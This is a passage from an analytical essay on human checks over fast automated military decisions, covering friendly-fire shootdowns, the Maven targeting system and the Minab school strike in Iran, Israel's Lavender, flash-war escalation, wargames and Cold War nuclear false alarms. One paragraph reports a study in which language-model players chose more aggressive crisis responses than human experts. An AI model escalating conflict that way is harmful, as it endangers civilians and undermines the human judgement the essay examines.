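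Such mistakes happened before current software existed. Abraham (2026) recalls in *Iran war* that American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, and that an official review found failures of command, communication, coordination and identification. Having pilots identify aircraft by eye instead of relying on automated identification would not eliminate these mistakes.

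### How the Army and Navy trained their crews

The US Army gave people a different role in its automated defences than the Navy did. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense against the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but over Iraq in 2003 nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match.

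Hawley, the Patriot psychologist, argued that the Army had misunderstood the skills that automation requires. Its crews practised set drills, but supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than following its recommendations, because the supervisor needs to know when its classifications are likely to be wrong. According to Scharre, a lieutenant fresh out of training was in charge of the crew that shot down the Tornado.

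The captain of an Aegis ship, who usually has around two decades of service, is responsible for the decision to fire. Scharre describes crews who discuss and test the conditions for automatic fire before they need them, and treat the settings as the captain's decisions written down in advance. He found this much safer than the Army's approach in 2003.

The Gettysburg case weakens that comparison. The Navy had left the decision to an experienced captain, but the investigation found that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The captain of Vincennes had also relied on his team's reports. Leaving the decision to people protects against a wrong classification only if someone has the time, skill and information to challenge it. After the Gettysburg accident, the Navy started 15 training initiatives.

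The Army's and Navy's records are also hard to compare because their tasks differ. A Patriot battery defending against ballistic missiles may have less time to decide than a ship tracking an aircraft, and it may not know about every friendly flight nearby. If the Army copied the Navy's procedures, it would still need the staff and data links to make them work.

### What the cases have in common

In the four cases where someone clearly decided to fire under a short deadline, information that could have prevented the mistake existed outside the track in question:

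| Case | Time available | Main fault in the display | Where to find better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Less than a minute for the final decision | A wrong "F-14" label | Altitude on the ship's own consoles, or USS Sides |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | A jet classified as a missile | Headquarters, if the link had worked |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | A direction wrong by more than 100 degrees | The coordination centre, if the message had got through |
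| Gettysburg, 2024 | Enough to prevent it, according to investigators | Friendly jets labelled "unknown" | The aircraft carrier |

More time to decide would have helped most over Tehran and in the Tornado case, where the object's later movements or another radio call could have corrected the error. The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg had time for a useful check but did not make it. Checking a second source, which took about 20 seconds in an earlier example, would have been possible in the time available in most of these cases, but only if the link worked and someone saw a reason to ask.

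The crews also treated the lack of a radio reply or a friendly IFF signal as evidence of an attack. Flight 655 did not answer the radio, and IFF did not identify the Tornado or Gettysburg's jets as friendly. This did not prove that the aircraft were hostile, but all four crews were expecting an attack, and three had recently been under fire or had seen their own side attacked. That made it easier to believe the aircraft were hostile, even though most of the aircraft nearby were harmless.

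Automation bias does not explain all of these cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification. On Vincennes, the advisers trusted their colleagues over the system's correct altitude reading. Gettysburg's crew relied on an IFF system that they wrongly believed was working. That error is closer to automation bias, but nobody had told them about the fault.

### The cases without inquiries

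These cases are on record because they went badly, and people rarely write long reports about crews that correctly shoot down a missile or leave an airliner alone. Around the time of its accident, the Truman's group also shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. By then the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times, Marine Corps Times reports.

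Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what the mistakes are compared with. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the main campaign and nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. Including the two friendly jets, Patriot made 11 engagements, 18% of them mistaken. Measured against all flights, there was one mistaken engagement for about every 20,500, although many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot battery. Both figures are accurate, and they differ so much because friendly flights vastly outnumbered real missiles.

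Counting only losses also leaves out mistakes that ended harmlessly. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American drone over the Red Sea, but a technical malfunction kept the missiles from reaching the drone, according to Business Insider. A crew's mistake in holding fire may also go unnoticed if the enemy misses. If the enemy hits, the inquiry that follows encourages crews to fire. After an Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors on USS Stark in 1987, new rules of engagement stressed that American commanders did not have to wait for the enemy to shoot first. Vincennes operated under those rules a year later.

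Studying only the accidents also makes it hard to tell which failures caused them. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting in and around the Red Sea, and Navy officials described the IFF problem as fleet-wide, yet only Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly jet there, so the fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. Reduced radar coverage, a new watch and poor communication may also have been common on nights when nothing went wrong. Investigators could compare recordings of ordinary watches with the night of the accident, noting how often a friendly aircraft appeared as "unknown", how long the crew took to correct the label, and what prompted them to check.

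## Approving large target lists quickly

The crews in those shootdowns believed a weapon was heading for them, so they felt they could not delay the decision. A headquarters planning air strikes can usually delay its decisions, because its own commanders set the pace of the attacks.

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast that pace can be. In its first hours, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, and people still disagree about how much software was to blame.

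### From a detection to a strike order

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. In 2024, the command's version drew on 179 sources of data, according to CSIS, and displayed them on a single map. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Together, the two accounts give roughly this path for a newly detected target:

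| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in an image | Confirm or reject the label |
| Select | Records the location and helps rank the target against others | Decide whether it is lawful and worth attacking |
| Match a weapon | Ranks aircraft or units by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
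| Assess | Shows video of the result and stores the damage report | Decide whether to attack again |

Learned models detect the targets, but much of the time saved comes from having all the data in one place. Stanley told Congress that analysts used to swivel between eight disconnected screens. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, said that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took an hour got about two minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, the staff could spend six minutes analysing each target and still get through ten times as many.

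A building that intelligence agencies already know about goes through a different process. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns a particular office to update each entry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report. Staff nominate a target, lawyers review it, and a three-star commander usually approves it. During planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

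According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people normally check such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images. Maven's recognition accuracy matters less for these targets because their identity comes from the database entry.

Maven also includes large language models, which can summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary language. Early in the war, it used Anthropic's Claude. Sources disagree about what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mainly helps the other parts of Maven work together.

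The comparison mentioned earlier, between 20 people using Maven and 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, comes from Probasco, who based it on interviews and a visit to one exercise. The 20 people were practising, whereas the 2,000 were fighting a war, and the paper doesn't report how many targets each team handled or got wrong. The comparison is good evidence of a large saving in labour, but it is little help in judging the quality of the decisions.

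### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS. By 11 March they had hit more than 5,500, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

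According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief gave another figure in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit: 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The declaration was about the contribution of another language model, xAI's Grok, so the figure may not cover every strike in that period.

The table shows how long one person working around the clock would have for each target, and how much work it would take to give each one 20 minutes:

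| Pace | Time per target for one approver | Work needed at 20 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 114 hours a day |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 167 hours a day |
| 1,000 in a day | 86 seconds | 333 hours a day |
| 1,000 in an hour | 3.6 seconds | 333 hours every hour |

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to reach the last of these rates, although they count decisions to dismiss targets as well as decisions to attack them. If a team of 20 divided the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The first day's pace in Iran is much less demanding. A large headquarters could provide 333 hours of checking with 42 people each working one eight-hour shift.

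The figure of 86 seconds does not describe what anyone did. No public account gives the number of people who approved targets or shows whether they approved them one at a time or in groups. Much of the work also took place before the war. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades. An officer who approved a target in a minute on 28 February may have been confirming a week of earlier work.

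This preparation would have helped less as the campaign went on. American forces hit about 7,500 more targets between 11 March and early April, or nearly 280 a day. Some of these were presumably new, so they had to be checked during the campaign. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. Even an old target needs a recent check, because a building's use can change after its file is complete.

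### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two target-recommendation systems in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel suggested buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, a machine-learning system, scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer said he had spent 20 seconds on each target, which the outlets reported was often just long enough to confirm that the person was male.

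The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts may differ partly because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. No published records show how long the checks took, so the 20-second figure rests on the officers' testimony.

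If the figures are right, checking all 37,000 people took about 206 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each would have taken about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 analysts. A month's delay was possible, so the shortage of time was largely chosen. The experiment with Israeli personnel described earlier found no automatic trust in machines, but it did not test people who approve targets day after day.

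### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a former base building. Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, according to *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Irish Times. Satellite images showed three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls, and the nearby watchtowers were gone. The Washington Post found that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017 and that the school appeared in business listings.

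28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff started calling parents to collect their children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes a father who picked up his 10-year-old son. He offered two young relatives a ride, but they said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

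Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school and how much time passed between them. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three strikes on the compound, with enough time after the first for the principal to move children to a prayer room and call their parents. A father who was outside told the Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. An interval of several minutes might have given someone time to call off the later missiles, but ten seconds would not have.

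The number of deaths is also uncertain. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, most of them children. According to the AP, Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but CNN interpreted the state media figures as 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and estimates that 157 to 168 people died. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children.

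### What the inquiries found

The first accounts blamed people. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The DIA's data still labelled the school as a military target, and officers at Central Command had used it to create the coordinates. Officials could not explain why nobody had double-checked the data. They said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime", as Klare recounts.

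A week later, Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a close comparison of satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. That is a reasonable argument for using software to check targets, but it does not show what Maven did.

Later reports traced the error back several years. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

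The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. That may not fully explain the mistake, because the play area had been visible since 2017. Someone examining a 2019 image could have seen signs of a school, but only by looking for them.

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The command then restricted access to a handful of officers, according to Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report. CNN's sources also said that military leaders had never ordered a fuller intelligence review, which the DIA usually conducts after a notable strike. The sources thought the findings could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the DIA review and that the delay came from having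 to examine failures going back years.

In September, Bloomberg gave a different account of the software's role, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

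The incorrect record came from a human intelligence process, and overreliance on AI was one cause among several, so Bloomberg's report does not clear the people whom earlier accounts blamed. Its new information comes from anonymous sources describing an unreleased review, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

Members of Congress have demanded the findings since at least July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the Pentagon to set a release date. Bloomberg then reported that officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. As of early December, the review still does not appear to be public. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

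### Bad data, too little checking, or the machine

The data was wrong, according to all the detailed accounts. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the target list if its entry had been correct. But any large database contains some outdated entries, and checks exist partly to catch them. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

Checks for outdated entries become more important as the number of targets grows. If 1% of entries are outdated and checks catch nine out of ten of those, a force that attacks 1,000 targets will hit one wrong site, and a force that attacks 13,000 will hit 13. To attack more targets without making more mistakes, a force needs better data or better checks.

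The checks clearly failed at Minab, though it is less clear why. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, to test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. No public account establishes whether Central Command vetted the target. Just Security points out that the lawyers' review could not have caught the error if the lawyers relied on the same outdated label.

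A useful check could have been quick. Searching public maps and websites for 1,000 targets, at five minutes each, would take 83 hours, or one day's work for about ten people. The US military also had years to look at this building. A lack of time therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have left older targets without an updated check.

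Defense One goes further and concludes that targets were being selected faster than staff could verify them. The missed check alone does not show this, because staff had also missed the school when they were working slowly. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, pointed to a shortage of skilled people. He said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that he could barely find people to do the work in 2017. He also said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

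The evidence that Maven's recommendation contributed is weaker, because it depends mostly on Bloomberg's sources. The site was probably on a target list long before, and planners might have chosen it without Maven, since it appeared to be part of a naval base. But Maven may have affected the timing. At 10:15 that morning, Iranian state media announced the closure of schools across the country. If Maven's ranking moved the site from a later day to the first day, it may have led to a strike on a full school instead of an empty one.

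The recommendation may also have made the old label look more reliable than it was. An entry in Maven with coordinates and a high rank can look like the result of fresh analysis, even if the software has only copied it from the database.

Maven's records could help investigators tell these explanations apart. The records might show how long reviewers kept the Minab entry open and which sources they consulted. Investigators could also compare how often reviewers rejected targets that Maven recommended and targets that people proposed. If reviewers checked both kinds equally briefly, workload or poor procedure would be a better explanation than trust in the machine.

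### More software to check the targets

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command has added more public information to the process.

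Such a tool could save a lot of work. Suppose it compares 10,000 entries with public maps, and 100 of the entries are outdated. If it flags 90 of those and 5% of the others, analysts will have 585 entries to examine. At 20 minutes each, that takes 195 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to examine every entry. But the tool would miss ten outdated entries, and analysts might examine those less carefully because it hadn't flagged them.

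Maven also cannot correct the official database by itself. A warning will help only if someone updates the entry. Otherwise, the warning may have no more effect than the analyst's 2019 note.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. That rule might not have saved the school, because the DIA's outdated entry was a non-AI source, and checking Maven's recommendation against it would have seemed to confirm the target. Whether the second source is current and independent of the first matters more than whether software searches it.

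### What the final decision means

The military's main reply to its critics is that people make every final decision. Admiral Cooper said so in March, and Pentagon officials repeated in September that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident a human was in the loop (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, though this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

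Critics answer that a person can make the final decision without really checking the target. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just rely on the machine's output. Oliverio reports that witnesses made a similar argument to Congress on 16 September. That hearing was apparently the one on military AI and human rights announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

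Both sides may be right about Minab. A commander probably did approve the target, but the approval did not reveal that it was a school. The military's reply establishes who is responsible, which matters in law. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the United States clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, a duty that applies whether the error began with a person or a machine. But the reply does not show how much the approving officer knew or how long they had to consider the target.

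The critics' case is also incomplete, because nobody has published an error rate for the campaign in Iran or a comparable rate for earlier ones. Klare notes only that journalists documented damage to other civilian facilities there. Outdated data also caused mistakes when targeting was slower. The planners of the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade reportedly relied on an old map. Maven might have reduced the share of strikes that were mistaken but increased the number of mistaken strikes, because it made so many more strikes possible.

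*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. It would be especially useful to know how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, and why. If they rejected 50 of the first 1,000 because the intelligence was old, the reviewers were actually checking the targets. If they rejected none, either the list was already almost perfect or their approval was close to the formality that critics describe.

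## Speed on both sides and the risk of escalation

The critics' last premise is that the danger grows when both sides speed up. In the campaign against Iran, American commanders largely set their own pace. In a war against an opponent with similar weapons and software, both sides might feel they had to hurry.

### Why neither side wants to wait

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are in a crisis, and each has sensors to detect the other's missiles. A country that spends ten minutes checking an alarm is less likely to start a war by mistake than one that responds immediately. But if the attack is real, it may lose most of its missiles on the ground while it checks. The country that hurries gets the military benefit, while both countries bear the added risk of an accidental war. Each therefore has a reason to spend less time checking than would be safest for both.

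This reasoning applies only if firing early is an advantage. If a country's missiles could survive an attack and be launched in response the next day, the country would lose almost nothing by taking ten minutes to check.

RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary from an American research organisation, applies the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. A state that faces such weapons may fear a sudden, crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first. Once fighting moves faster than political decisions, leaders lose the time to exchange signals and look for a way to end the conflict. And if one side slows its attacks as a sign of restraint, a machine programmed to exploit every opening may use the lull to advance.

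A rough calculation shows how much checking could matter. Suppose each country has a 1% chance per day of a serious false alarm, the crisis lasts 30 days, and checks catch nine false alarms in ten. Two countries over 30 days make 60 chances for something to go wrong. If *r* is the daily chance that a country acts on a false alarm, and it is the same for both, then:

chance of at least one mistaken action = 1 − (1 − *r*)^60

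| Who checks | Chance that at least one country acts on a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 45% |
| Only one | 28% |
| Both | 6% |

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The formula treats days and countries as independent, but one faulty part can cause several alarms in a week. For the same average rate, such clusters make a given month less likely to contain any alarm. Other dependencies raise the risk. If one country reacts to a false alarm by moving its bombers, the other may see the movement and raise its own alarm. Checks may also fail more often in a crisis, when people expect an attack.

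The calculation also assumes that a country always acts on an unchecked alarm. If leaders acted on only one in ten, the risk without any checks would be 6%, not 45%. "Acting" could also mean something much less serious than a nuclear strike, so the 45% is not a forecast of war.

When one country hurries, the other also has more reason to hurry. Suppose neither wants war, so each would attack only because of a false alarm. Each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, and its sensors detect every real attack. If the rival checks its alarms, its chance of attacking by mistake is 0.1% per day, so about one in 11 alarms at home is real. If the rival stops checking, that chance rises to 1%, and half of the alarms at home are real. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of spiral as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

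### Flash crashes and flash wars

A "flash war" is a conflict that software escalates before people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts how Scharre used the episode in *Army of None*. Trading programs had reacted to one another's moves and produced a combined effect that nobody had planned.

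Rival militaries keep their software secret, so nobody can test beforehand how their automated systems will interact. A ship's automatic defences could pass every test and still cause an enemy's automatic defences to fire.

Exchanges can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such "circuit breakers", as Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018). American regulators found that a five-second automatic pause in futures trading had helped to stop the market's fall in 2010. No authority can pause two armies the way an exchange can pause all its traders at once.

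The comparison fails on speed because a computer can trade in milliseconds, while weapons have to travel. Even the fast sea-skimming missile in the earlier example needs about 30 seconds to cover 27.6 kilometres, and an intercontinental missile needs about 30 minutes. Cyberattacks and jamming come closer to the speed of trading. The market also recovered because buyers saw bargains, and exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades. The sinking of a ship can't be reversed, and the loss may make leaders less willing to stop.

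Software can still reduce the time an opponent has to decide. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar, gave Keating the example of an American attempt to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The launch fails, and battle management software reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That may be the most efficient choice, but it could leave China only seconds, rather than minutes, to judge whether the attack is nuclear.

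A flash war does not require weapons that fire by themselves. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of such a war, in which leaders in Washington and Beijing authorise a limited nuclear exchange. In their story, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards even the people who made the decision are unsure what caused the war.

Some strategists see a use for giving up control. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out the window shows he cannot swerve. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with weapons programmed to fire on any ship that crossed the line. The threat would have been more believable, but Kennedy could not have made an exception for a ship that crossed by mistake.

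### What wargames have found

RAND tested machine-speed conflict in a wargame and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

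The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, summarises the main moves:

1. The United States and Japan held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
3. China turned to submarine attacks on shipping. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
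4. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
5. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties.

The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

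The moves suggest that the escalation also had causes other than speed. The Americans misread the blockade because they did not understand the AI's reasoning, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft carried little risk. Wong said that the first deaths changed the game. RAND did not report running the same scenario without AI for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the escalation came from speed.

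The game supports the idea that the slower side is at a disadvantage. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people, which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers less likely to cause escalation, but China then decided when the conflict would intensify.

A better-controlled experiment was more reassuring. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which the organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies. But the games tested how players responded to a rival's technology, and a player who is calm about a rival's AI might behave differently with three minutes left to decide.

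Keating took part in a newer exercise at Stanford's Hoover Institution in the autumn of 2025. Players acting as senior Chinese officers had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The system could gain them seconds against an attack, but it was only 95% accurate in tests. They switched it on and required a person to give the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, which brought the two countries close to war.

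The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a human in the loop no matter how dangerous the crisis became, even though they were told the system was reliable. The players were not risking real ships, however, and commanders who had just lost one might choose differently.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, which is a reason not to let a chatbot choose the response to an alarm, but this is weak evidence about the effects of detecting a missile sooner.

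### Three nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning systems provide better evidence than wargames because their alarms occurred in real operations, and the people who handled them believed that a mistake could destroy their countries. However, the computers ran conventional software, not learned models.

American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Satellites later raised this to 25–30 minutes. For missiles launched from submarines near the American coast, an early radar system gave only three to seven minutes. Even with a longer warning, officials expected the president to have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, because confirming an attack and reaching the president would take up some of the warning time.

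| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles | Simulated attack data in the live system | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | A faulty 46-cent chip | The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
| 26 September 1983 | 5 American missiles | Sunlight reflected from clouds | A real attack would probably have been much larger |

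In the 1979 case, software for testing the computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, put a simulated Soviet attack on the live displays. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Establishing that there was no attack took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists and eight according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that people were more sceptical of the warning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time.

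The alarm of June 1980 began after NORAD's computers had analysed the data. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to test the lines, normally reporting zero missiles, but a faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. At one point, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Duty officers suspected a fault from the beginning, but took 32 minutes to end the conference call about the threat, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive.

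During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors showed no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. In either case, a second source of data, rather than Brzezinski's own judgement, stopped the alarm from reaching the president.

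The Soviet case of 1983 depended much more on one man's judgement. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors, but he called it a false alarm. Rodriguez recounts that Petrov reasoned the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and that he had a "funny feeling" the machine was wrong. Rodriguez writes that reporting an attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation, but nobody can know that, because other officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide.

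### How close the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted how often American staff had to deal with unclear data. In the 18 months to June 1980, staff held 3,703 routine conference calls, about seven a day, and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a second stage, which brought in senior officers. No alarm had ever reached the third stage, which would have included the president.

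Four serious alarms in 18 months is a rate of about 0.7% a day, close to the 1% in the earlier calculation. If two countries each had alarms at that rate and acted on all of them, the chance of at least one mistaken action in a 30-day crisis would be about 36%. But only two of the four alarms came from computer faults. One of the others came from a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, and the other from real Soviet missiles in a training exercise.

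The checks caught all four serious alarms, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the checks were. Even checks with a one-in-four chance of missing each serious alarm would catch four in a row about a third of the time.

The two senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, told lawmakers in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements partly concern different things, since starting a bomber's engines falls far short of dropping a bomb but is still a military move that an opponent might notice.

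In 1980, reporters asked whether an American alert could trigger a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could say only that he hoped the Soviet system had equally good safeguards. After the 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". He wrote days after the press had reported the alarm, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert at the time. No known chain reaction followed. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have done more in response if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

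A shorter warning time would have made the most difference in the 1979 false alarm. Checking took six to eight minutes, which still left about 20 before a land-based missile could arrive but would have used up all the warning of an attack from a submarine near the coast. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines before anyone had established the cause of the alarm. This did little harm because they could switch the engines off again. If launching missiles had been the only way to save the nuclear force, acting within the same two minutes could have led to disaster.

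A more trusted machine might have made the 1980 alarm harder to recognise as false. Officers could see the raw sensor indications on the same boards as the computer's count, so they noticed the two disagreed. A modern display that combined everything into a single estimate of "2,020 missiles, 99% confidence" would have hidden the contradiction. But software could also compare the count with the sensors in a fraction of a second and warn of the mismatch. After 3 June, engineers added a similar program to recognise the error if it returned. It returned three days later, but the program failed to catch it immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again.

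Petrov reasonably expected a first strike to involve far more than five missiles. That reasoning would also be less safe today, because a limited attack, or one meant only to kill a country's leaders, could look much like what he saw.

### The case for better sensors

Supporters of better detection can point to the same history. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that America's warning satellites have been most useful for assuring leaders that nobody had launched missiles. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* makes the same case about American and Russian systems. In 1979, evidence from American satellites ended the alarm.

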